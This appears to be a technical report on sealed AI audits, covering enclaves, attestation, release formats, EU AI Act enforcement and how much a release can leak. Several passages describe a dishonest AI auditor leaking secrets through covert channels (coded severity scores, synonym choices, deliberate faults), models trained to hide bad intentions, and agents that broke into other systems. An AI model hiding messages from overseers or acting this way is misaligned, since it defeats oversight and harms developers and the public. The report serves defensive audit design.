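# What an AI Auditor May Report from Inside a Secure Enclave: Choosing the Form of Its Findings

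## How a sealed audit works and the five forms a finding can take

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the way a company built it, by someone outside the company. The simplest audits put questions to a finished model and score the answers. Finding out how the company trained the model requires access to the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model), the training data, and the training logs. Companies seldom hand these over. In a sealed audit, an AI agent examines them inside locked hardware, and the outside world receives only a finding, in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. The finding might be a yes or no, a score, a filled-in report, evidence with parts blacked out, or a statistic with noise added. The form affects how much an outsider can do with the finding and how much the company reveals.

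### Why developers refuse

Weights and data are files, and once someone has copied a file, the owner cannot get the copy back. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, write that a developer who publishes a model risks losing its edge over competitors and its ability to see or prevent dangerous uses. Handing the files to a single auditor carries the same risks on a smaller scale. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting and so has an interest in the matter, says the main reason leading laboratories hold back is leakage of weights and architecture, and adds that even the size of the weights file can be sensitive.

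This secrecy has already hindered outside review. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its training had accidentally graded models on their private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* asked whether such a small share of faulty training could still have taught the models to keep quiet about bad intentions. The answer depended on how much training OpenAI had done in total. OpenAI's staff knew the figure but left it out as commercially sensitive, so the reviewer had to guess.

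Overseers also need secrecy, because a developer who has seen the test questions can cheat on the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes hiding the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the auditor.

### The enclave and its attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer where the machine's operator cannot see or alter the code as it runs. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the computer's operating system.

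*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the hardware behind this. The chip blocks other programs from the enclave's memory and encrypts data sent to the ordinary memory chips, so even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only scrambled data. At start-up, the chip computes a hash of the code it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the code changes. This hash is called the measurement. The chip signs it with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer fused into the silicon, and the signed statement is called the attestation. A remote user can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they expected. They send a fresh random number with each request so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.

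An attestation identifies the code, but it cannot by itself convince anyone that the code has some desirable property, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out. For example, a program that sends every file to a competitor can have a valid attestation. Both parties therefore have to read the code before its fingerprint is useful to them, and they need a way to confirm that the running program came from the source they read.

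Gloria Z lists further gaps. If the measurement leaves out a setting that changes the program's behaviour, two quite different programs can share a fingerprint. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys could in principle forge an attestation for any code. An operator can also start a second, unexamined enclave on the same machine. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of inspecting the chips the biggest problem. It is most serious in a treaty between states, where the audited side has the hardware in its own buildings and may have influence over the firm that made it.

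### One audit, from loading to release

A sealed audit has three parties. The auditor is an AI agent inside the enclave that examines the developer's model and records. The overseer is the regulator, treaty body or outside evaluator that receives the result. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls the developer the prover and the overseer the verifier.

A sealed audit begins with a document, which *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third Party Auditing* (a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, with a working prototype) calls a plan. The plan lists the data that will go in, the steps the enclave will carry out, including the exact wording of each instruction to the model, and the outputs that may leave. By signing it, both sides fix the release format (the form that anything leaving the enclave must take) before anyone has seen any evidence.

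In the exchange Schnabl and colleagues describe, the enclave starts from the agreed code, generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and produces an attestation that covers both the code and the public key. Once both sides have checked the attestation, the developer encrypts its weights and logs so that only this enclave can open them, and the overseer does the same with any test questions it wants to keep private. The developer also makes a commitment, a hash of each file that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. In Rowstron's system, the auditor stops the audit if a file it opens does not match its hash.

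Then the auditor investigates. In the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built around a small open model, this step was a fixed benchmark that produced a single aggregate result. An agent can instead open files, search logs, write short programs to count things, and go back when a number looks odd. It then reaches a finding, which means its conclusion and the evidence for it, all still inside the enclave.

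Before anything leaves the enclave, a release check compares the draft with the agreed format and blocks or trims whatever does not fit. Anything that leaves counts as a release, including a refusal or an error message. The enclave signs the result together with the hashes of the audit code and the developer's files, so the overseer can confirm which code examined which files. The next audit starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory.

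The loading stage is an obvious weak point. One reader of *Auditor in a Box* objected that data a party selects and submits is too easy to tamper with, and that the box should query the data centre directly. A commitment does not answer this objection, because it proves only that the file has not changed since the developer hashed it, and the file could already have been falsified or incomplete by then. *Auditor in a Box* offers a partial remedy for recurring audits. A human evaluator with access to the whole system decides which questions to ask, sets up the automated check, and returns periodically to confirm that it still draws on the company's real production systems.

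### Input privacy and output privacy

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy lets other people process your information without seeing it. Output privacy prevents the person who receives the result from inferring the information that went in. In the paper's example of a mailed letter, the envelope provides input privacy because the postal service can carry the letter without reading it. Output privacy depends on what the writer put in the letter, so a better envelope doesn't improve it.

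Trask and colleagues place secure enclaves among the tools for input privacy. For output privacy they point mainly to differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics. The distinction matters for sealed audits. If the agreed code let the auditor write anything, and the auditor pasted a block of the developer's weights into its report, the enclave would still have worked as designed, because the agreed code ran, nobody looked in, and the overseer received what the code released. An enclave can enforce a limit on outputs, since the release check is part of the attested code, but the parties have to choose that limit by setting the release format.

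A tight limit on what an auditor may report creates what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem, which is that people often cannot trust a single fact without the facts around it. A driving licence shows a bartender far more than the holder's age, but the bartender would not accept a date of birth cut out of it. An auditor's bare "yes" is similarly hard to trust, although the attestation restores some trust by showing how the answer was produced. The five formats differ largely in how much supporting information accompanies the finding.

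### A model as the trusted third party

When two parties distrust each other, the old solution is to have a neutral person they both trust look at everything and report only the answer. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving that role to a machine learning model. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, and the inputs and outputs allowed. The model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task, and it must keep no memory between uses. Information must flow only along routes that the parties have fixed and can verify.

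One of their examples resembles an AI audit. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a prompt and connect the model to the code and the database. The system can output only YES or NO.

Cryptographers can already do some of this with mathematical guarantees, but only for tasks that someone can write down as a precise calculation, which excludes questions like "Is this data stored in a way that would endanger the customer?" Shumailov and colleagues concede that their approach offers a weaker guarantee, because it relies on confidence in the model and its surroundings rather than on proofs. In a small test, they showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model long since superseded, a thousand random graphs with coloured nodes and asked whether any two neighbouring nodes shared a colour. It was right 35%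 of the time. It did better at writing a program to do the checking, which suggests that an auditor should use code when it needs to count something.

In September 2026, Duddu and He published *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which presents what they describe as the first full implementation of the idea. They first measured how much leaks without extra protection. They put three ordinary open models in an enclave, gave each a private document, and used hostile questions to try to extract the names, places and dates in it. Two of the models revealed sensitive details every time, and the third did so in 57% of cases. The details leaked through the models' answers, without anyone breaking into the enclave.

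Their remedy has two layers. They retrain the model to resist extraction, and they add a monitor, a second model that reads each answer before it leaves. If the monitor finds a secret, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without it. With both layers in place, between 1% and 3% of the answers to hostile questions still leaked something, counting hints and paraphrases as well as exact words. The enclave also signs more than its own code. For each answer it produces

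signature = Sign(Hash(prompt, inputs, model, output), random number),

where the inputs and the model enter as attestations of their own hashes. A separate signature covers the monitor's verdict. A regulator can then confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer from data that the developer had committed to, and that the check really ran.

Duddu and He call their leakage rates a lower bound because they used an automatic detector to mark the secrets, and any secret it missed could not count as a leak. The detector looked for personal details such as names, places, dates and phone numbers. A developer's secrets are more often things like a grading rule or the mix of tasks in training, which such a detector is not built to recognise.

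The two papers also achieve output privacy in different ways. Shumailov and colleagues mostly restrict what the model can output, whereas Duddu and He let it write freely and then screen the text. The five release formats combine these approaches in different proportions.

### One finding in five formats

The formats are easier to compare using an invented case, in which a developer has pledged not to reward a model on the content of its private reasoning. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn not to write it. *Auditor in a Box* uses training on private reasoning as an example of something worth asking a laboratory about regularly. Real lapses have happened, including at OpenAI. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code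 see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (scored attempts at a task).

In the invented case, the auditor draws 10,000 training episodes at random from one run and finds that 412 break the pledge. If the sample is fair, probably between 3.7% and 4.5% of all episodes in the run break it. All 412 are spreadsheet tasks, and the script that graded them took points off whenever the model's reasoning mentioned the grader. Inside the enclave, the auditor holds the script, the log entry for each episode and the developer's commitments to those files. The developer would prefer that nobody learn what else the script rewards or how much of its training consists of spreadsheet work.

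A binary verdict is a yes or no answer to one agreed question. A severity score places the finding on a scale whose steps the two sides defined in advance. A structured incident report is a form with fixed fields, most of which accept only a number or an entry from a list. Redacted excerpts are pieces of the evidence with the secret parts blacked out.

A differentially private summary is a statistic with enough random noise added that including or excluding any one episode barely changes the odds of any given result. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of this guarantee, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee and more noise. For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, and sets its scale to 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time.

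| Format | What the overseer receives | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Did any sampled episode break the pledge? Yes. | The number of breaches, their kind and cause, and all the evidence |
| Severity score | Severity 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. | The count, the kind of breach, and the auditor's reasons for choosing 3 |
| Structured incident report | Breach: reasoning text affected reward. Episodes sampled: 10,000. Breaches: 412. Task type: office software. Apparent cause: grading script. | The script, the logs, and anything for which the form has no field |
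| Redacted excerpts | One line of the grading script: "if reasoning mentions grader, subtract [redacted]". Log entries for two of the 412 episodes, with the task text blacked out. | The rest of the script, the other 410 log entries, and the total count |
| Differentially private summary | About 409 of 10,000 sampled episodes broke the pledge (ε = 0.5). | The exact count, the episodes concerned, the cause, and the script |

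## Deciding what the overseer must be able to do and what must stay secret

A "yes" or a "severity 3" may be enough, depending on what the overseer intends to do with it. A regulator that wants grounds to ask another question needs very little detail, while one that intends to fine a company needs dates, documents and evidence of fault. The overseer therefore begins by writing down the decision that each finding has to support, and the developer writes down what it must keep secret. The release format has to give the overseer enough information for those decisions without revealing the developer's secrets.

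### How a regulator's needs grow: the European example

The EU's AI Act shows how a regulator's needs grow as its decisions become harsher. Part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which are large models with many uses. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

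Requesting information requires the least justification. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, a request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers. It need not show that anyone broke a rule. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By October it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's questions needed more than a yes or no. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,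 it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

The Commission can then evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows this when the developer's answers are insufficient or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A finding that supports the decision to evaluate has to identify the model and give a reason to look further, but it need not prove a breach. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, the Commission's access can include source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything that the developer's own employees can reach.

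The regulation has no specific provision for enclaves, but the Commission chooses the technical means of access and could choose one. However, a developer that offered access only through an enclave that outputs a single yes or no might break the rule against constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation also calls for outside experts to be independent of AI developers and to sign declarations of interest, which suits people and firms better than software. An AI auditor would presumably work as an appointed expert's tool, and an auditor built on a rival developer's model would invite objections.

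In the European Commission's text, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with particular duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks for a systemic risk to be reduced, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the overseer needs to know how severe the risk is and some of the evidence for it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) is enough for the Commission to keep a model off the market. A short, quick release may then be more useful than a full one that arrives late.

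A fine requires evidence of fault. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission fine a developer for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, so the finding must also include dates. In the invented case of the grading script, the count of 412 breaches does not show fault, but a log entry showing that an engineer noticed the problem and left the script running might.

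The finding also has to be tied to a rule in the law. The developer's pledge in the invented case is only a promise, so the Commission would have to connect the breach to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. This step can be contentious, as with the agent break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

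### Clearing a model, and accusing a state

An auditor clears a model when it has found no breach, but it may have missed some. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 training episodes at random and finds no breach. The true rate could still be about 0.03%, because at that rate one such sample in twenty would contain no breaches. In a run of 100 million episodes, 0.03% is 30,000 breaches. When the auditor clears a model, it therefore has to state what it searched and how thoroughly.

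It also has to identify the exact version of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could swap versions between the test and the sale. A full description of the version might expose its architecture, so they suggest an arbitrary label that identifies the version and reveals nothing else. The developer's commitment to its weights file can serve as that label. A European clearance is still provisional, because the Commission can reopen a closed case if the clearance relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

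An accusation against a treaty partner is hypothetical for now, but it would probably need the strongest proof of all. The accusing state would have to persuade allies and neutral states that never had access to the enclave and may distrust the accuser, the accused and the chip's manufacturer. A finding that convinces the accuser could therefore fail to persuade these other states.

Each decision calls for a different mix of facts:

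| Decision | Rule and model | Severity | Date | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a model | Every rule in scope; the exact version | Nothing to report | Current | What the auditor searched, and how thoroughly |
| Ask for more information | A suspected rule; the model or developer | Not needed | Approximate | A reason to ask |
| Order a fix | The duty; the versions affected | Needed for systemic risks | Whether the breach continues | Evaluation results that support the concern |
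| Block a release | The rule apparently broken; the version due out | Serious and urgent, for an emergency block | Current | Prima facie in an emergency, more for a lasting ban |
| Fine | The exact duty; every version involved | Helps set the amount | Start and end | Intent or negligence, in a form the developer can answer |
| Accuse a treaty partner | The treaty clause; the model or site | Enough to justify a dispute | Recent or continuing | Evidence that other states can check |

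### The United States: a test nobody outside can read

In the United States, the federal test is secret. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most powerful models before release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the administration completed the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

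The government has also acted outside the framework. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

This secrecy limits what a sealed audit could do for a federal overseer. Two parties can agree on a yes-or-no question only if both know the standard behind it. A large company that has seen the framework could perhaps agree on a question with the government, but a small developer that hasn't seen it could not prepare for one. Anyone else who read the verdict would not know what standard the model had passed.

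### What officials must keep confidential

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, obliges everyone who applies the Act to respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. But the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A developer worried about a particular foreign government should therefore count that government's regulators among the possible readers of a release.

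Confidentiality duties bind officials who already hold the information, whereas an enclave stops most of it from reaching them. A developer could cite the "strictly necessary" rule to argue for the smallest release that supports the decision, and the Commission could reply that it is entitled to employee-level access. Neither argument has been tested against the other.

Margoni and King (2026) observe in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act already sends more sensitive information to narrower audiences. A sealed audit can do the same, with one release for the AI Office and a less detailed one for the public.

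The developer should give a reason for each item it lists as secret. A 2025 Oxford Law Blogs post warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming too much as proprietary. In formal proceedings, the European Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to describe every redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

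### The developer's list of secrets

Weights are the most valuable files, but a small leak harms them least. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. A rival company or hostile state that stole the weights would get the model without paying that. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and a thief with a few hundred weights has nothing usable. The danger is a leak that continues for a long time, or a leak of the model's internal values, from which someone might reconstruct the rest.

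A useful idea about architecture or training methods can fit into one sentence, and rival developers would profit most from learning it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival one year behind that learned everything would need nearly two-thirds less computing power for the same performance. Even a single number can be sensitive. OpenAI, for example, withheld the total amount of training from Redwood Research's review.

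Rivals would like to know the mix of training data, such as the share of spreadsheet work in the invented case. A copyright holder may need only one confirmed title in the dataset to start a lawsuit. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want secrecy to avoid copyright claims or to hide mishandled data. An overseer has little reason to protect such secrets. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, so they cannot list everything about the data as confidential.

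Personal and customer data concern people who take no part in the negotiation. A single leaked record can harm them, since a fraudster needs only one person's details and a customer's competitor might need only one contract that an employee pasted into a chatbot. The developer cannot waive these people's rights, so a format that satisfies both parties to the audit may still break data protection law.

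A rival that obtained a model's raw chains of thought, meaning its private reasoning, could train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it usually takes many examples. An attacker might need only one passage, if it showed how the model decides whether to refuse a request. The reasoning can also repeat what a customer typed, so even a short excerpt may expose personal data.

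Unpatched vulnerabilities are unfixed flaws in the developer's computers or in the safeguards around its model. Attackers could exploit these flaws, and the name of the affected component may be enough to show them where to look. Bucknall and colleagues note that details of a model's guardrails can help people get round them. Unlike the other secrets, a vulnerability can usually be disclosed safely once the developer has fixed it, so the parties can agree to delay that part of a release instead of removing it.

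### What ordinary answers have already revealed

Outsiders have extracted some of these secrets without access to the models' files. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and co-authors used the public interface to two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $20 in fees, they recovered the complete last layer of each model and its internal width, a design detail OpenAI had not published. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. All three models are now obsolete, and OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

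Researchers have extracted training data in a similar way. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and co-authors reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that about $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT produced more than 10,000 passages copied word for word from its training data.

Researchers still consider both problems current. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) says that people with ordinary customer access can work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, and distil even the most advanced models. The enclave tests that Duddu and He published two months earlier showed that a model can also leak documents it has just read.

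In their attack, Carlini and co-authors could ask as many questions as they were willing to pay for. An audit that releases one agreed answer reveals far less. But an overseer that returns every month with new questions begins to resemble an attacker, even if it has no bad intentions.

Restricting the interface also hinders honest evaluators, because they use the same details. The recovery of OpenAI's layers relied on the numerical scores that a model gives to possible next words. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these scores also let an evaluator reach a reliable result with fewer queries. Goyal and colleagues found that a model's internal values can be even more useful. They trained 1,500 small models and tried to detect when a developer had reported the response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the internal layers was decisive, and the early layers helped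 most. In a sealed audit, the auditor can use the scores and internal values inside the enclave without releasing them.

### The evaluator's secrets

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

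P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

Both sides have this problem if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R_M. In an audit, this happens when a developer asks to see the test question its model failed and the evaluator wants to reuse that question.

Test questions need protection because a developer could train its model on them, even by accident, and because some are dangerous in themselves, such as those measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues would also protect the evaluator's methods and scoring rules, because a developer that knows exactly what earns a good score can build its model to earn it. The European Commission's regulation offers some protection by allowing the Commission to make a developer switch off any logging of how the Commission uses the model.

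An enclave can protect both sides' secrets at once. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and the enclave ran only code that both had approved. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights.

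The trial used public stand-ins for both secrets, the old model GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential information. Beers and Toner expected the largest models to need significant further engineering. They also note that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could refuse any question, and they suggest legislation for owners who will not cooperate. Under Article 92, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

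## Counting how much a release can reveal

A developer that has listed its secrets needs to know whether a release could reveal them. The usual unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Each further bit halves the number of possibilities that remain. The most a release can reveal depends on how many different releases the format allows.

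### The counting rule

If a format has N possible values, a release in that format carries at most log2 N bits, which is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight options carries at most 3. This limit holds regardless of how large the secret files are or what the auditor did inside the enclave. The rule comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input.

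*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) analyzes programs that always produce the same output from the same secret. Such a program sorts all possible secrets into groups, one for each output, and someone who sees the output learns only which group the secret belongs to. In one example, the secret is a 32-bit number and the program releases its last five bits. Those bits can take 32 values, so the program sorts about 4.3 billion possible secrets into 32 groups of about 134 million each. The reader learns 5 bits, and the other 27 remain unknown.

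Smith measures the danger by the chance that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. When all secrets are equally likely, a release with N possible values multiplies that chance by N on average:

chance after the release = N × chance before it

The rule holds even if an AI auditor answers differently on different runs and a developer's secrets are not all equally likely. In Smith's general formula, each possible output adds at most the original chance of a correct guess, so N outputs cannot multiply that chance by more than N. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves a matching result for Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The leak cannot exceed the uncertainty about the output, which is at most log2 N bits. The leak reaches that limit only if the secret completely determines the output and all N outputs are equally likely.

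### The formats side by side

When an overseer receives several releases, the numbers of possibilities for each release multiply, so their bits add. Rowstron's system, for example, permits four answers to each question (true, false, unsure and error), with a suggested limit of 40 questions per session. That allows 4^40 different sequences of answers, or 80 bits.

Free text can reveal much more. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a page takes about 650 of them. If the model can choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, each one can carry up to 16.6 bits.

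| Release | Possible values | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One severity score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| One noisy count, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10,000 | 10,001 | 13.3 |
| A form with 20 fields and 8 options in each | 8^20 | 60 |
| 40 questions with four permitted answers | 4^40 | 80 |
| 36 scores from 0 to 10 | 11^36 | About 125 |
| One page of free text or quoted evidence | 100,000^650 | About 10,800 |
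| For comparison, a trillion 8-bit weights | | 8 trillion |

The noisy count is a differentially private summary, whose parameter ε separately limits what it shows about any one training record.

Numbers can reveal much more than menus. In the invented case of the grading script, a field for the exact number of breaches among 10,000 episodes can reveal up to 13.3 bits, more than four eight-option menus combined. Rounding to the nearest hundred leaves 101 possible values and halves the maximum to 6.7 bits. The overseer would read "about 400" instead of 412, which would rarely change its decision.

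None of these formats could carry the weights out in any useful time. At 80 bits a session and one session a day, copying a trillion weights would take about 270 million years. Even at a page of free text a day, it would take about two million years.

### Secrets that fit in a few bits

The count treats all bits alike, although some are worth far more than others. Revealing whether a developer uses a particular training technique takes 1 bit. Revealing which of 16 possible architectures it chose takes 4. A hyperparameter, a setting the developer fixes before training, takes about 13 bits if the reader wants three significant figures and already knows the size to within ten powers of ten. The figure for the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld from Redwood Research's reviewers, would take about the same.

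Together these four secrets come to about 31 bits. The 20-field form could carry all of them with nearly half its capacity left. A small format therefore protects the weights but may not protect the ideas behind them. To protect the ideas, the developer also has to control what the bits describe, through how the questions are worded and how the fields are defined.

### Honest and dishonest releases

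A release reaches the ceiling when someone uses every available value to pass on secrets. Suppose a dishonest auditor and its accomplice agree that a severity score of 1 means one architecture, 2 means another, and so on. Anyone else would see an ordinary score. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information that isn't part of the release's stated content. An honest score of 3 describes a breach and reveals almost nothing about the architecture.

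The gap is widest for free text. An honest page carries far less than 10,800 bits because grammar and subject matter make many of its words predictable. But a dishonest auditor that picks between two synonyms at a hundred places can hide 100 bits in a page that reads normally.

A dishonest questioner can extract a secret from an honest auditor. Rowstron gives the example of an overseer that asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks the same about each later bit. Every answer is true and in the permitted format, but the overseer learns an L-bit key in exactly L questions.

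At the other extreme, a permitted answer may tell the reader almost nothing. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a program that checks one guess at a random 64-bit password. The ceiling is 1 bit, but the guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the average leak is only about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits. If the guess is right, however, the questioner learns all 64 bits. The ceiling limits the average leak, so a single answer can exceed it. A rival who suspects that a developer uses an unusual technique might learn little from a no but a great deal from a yes.

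A developer that cannot rule out a dishonest auditor or questioner should count all the outputs a release's format allows, not just what a release typically reveals. Smith shows the risk with a program that hides most of a secret seven times out of eight and reveals all of it one time in eight. For a 256-bit secret, the average leak in Shannon's measure is about 32 bits, so most of the secret appears safe. Yet an attacker who waits for the right output gets all of it. Counting the possible outputs gives about 253 bits, which reflects this risk much better.

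### Repeated questions

A limit on each session offers little protection if the overseer can always book another session. Rowstron argues that 80 bits per session are too few to recover a 256-bit key. That is right for a single session, because at least 176 bits would remain unknown, but four sessions allow 320 bits, more than the whole key.

The number of sessions an attack actually takes depends on how much the questioner learns from each answer. A questioner who asks about one bit at a time and receives only true or false needs 256 questions, or seven sessions of 40. If the questioner can persuade the auditor to use the four possible answers to encode two bits at a time, the attack needs only 128 questions and finishes in the fourth session. The auditor would not notice the pattern across sessions, because each audit starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory.

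An overseer can also learn more from the same number of questions if it chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose a developer's training total is a whole number from 1 to 1,024 in some unit, and the overseer may ask ten times whether it exceeds a threshold. If the overseer must submit all ten thresholds in advance, the answers can only place the total in one of 11 ranges, each about 93 numbers wide. If it can choose each threshold after seeing the last answer, it can halve the range every time and find the exact total. Counting ten yes-or-no answers gives an upper limit of 10 bits in both cases, but the answers to the fixed questions reveal at most about 3.5 bits.

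Smith draws a similar contrast using password guesses. Forty guesses at the exact value of a secret sort the possibilities into only 41 groups, whereas 40 well-chosen comparisons can sort them into more than a trillion. Smith was concerned that his measure assigns 1 bit of leakage to a single question of either kind. Later researchers studied sequences of questions, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes how to compute the best finite questioning strategy by working backwards from the last question.

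Honest overseers need follow-up questions too. In Rowstron's system, the overseer is itself an AI agent that plans each question from the previous answer. A fixed list of questions would reveal less but make it harder to pursue an unexpected answer. If the parties allow follow-ups, they should assume that each answer reveals as much as its ceiling allows.

### Silence, errors and timing

Every outcome the overseer can distinguish counts as a possible value, even if the format doesn't mention it. If the auditor may answer only yes or no but the enclave sometimes crashes, the overseer can see three outcomes, so the release can reveal up to about 1.6 bits instead of 1.

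A missing answer can also reveal information, and how much depends on whether the session continues. In a session of 40 questions with four permitted answers each, a missing answer is a fifth possible outcome. If the overseer can carry on after each missing answer, the maximum the session can reveal rises from 80 bits to about 93. If the first missing answer ends the session, the maximum rises by less than half a bit, because a session can stop only once.

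Progress messages need more care, because the point at which they stop can reveal a secret. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that counts upwards in public and hangs when it reaches the secret number. The leading leak-checking tools of the time accepted such programs, because the instructions that count and print the numbers do not refer to the secret. But anyone watching learns the secret from the last number to appear. An enclave that announced each of 10,000 files as it finished them, and crashed partway through, could reveal 13.3 bits in the same way. The paper also proves that an attacker using this method can do no better than try the possibilities one by one. Each extra bit in the secret doubles the number of messages needed, so the method threatens secrets with few possible values, such as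 a design choice, but not a 256-bit key.

A dishonest machine can leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that computers trusted by different parties repeat the same check, and that a result leaves only if their answers match. One side's computer can then block a result by giving a wrong answer, and the missing result is a signal. Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per deliberate fault and wants the two sides to agree on a tolerable rate in advance.

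Counting one bit per fault underestimates how much a release can reveal if the overseer can see which checks failed. With 1,000 checks and at most five faults, there are about 8 trillion possible patterns of failure, so the release can reveal up to 43 bits. If the enclave instead reports only the total number of faults at the end, there are six possible values, so the release can reveal at most 2.6 bits.

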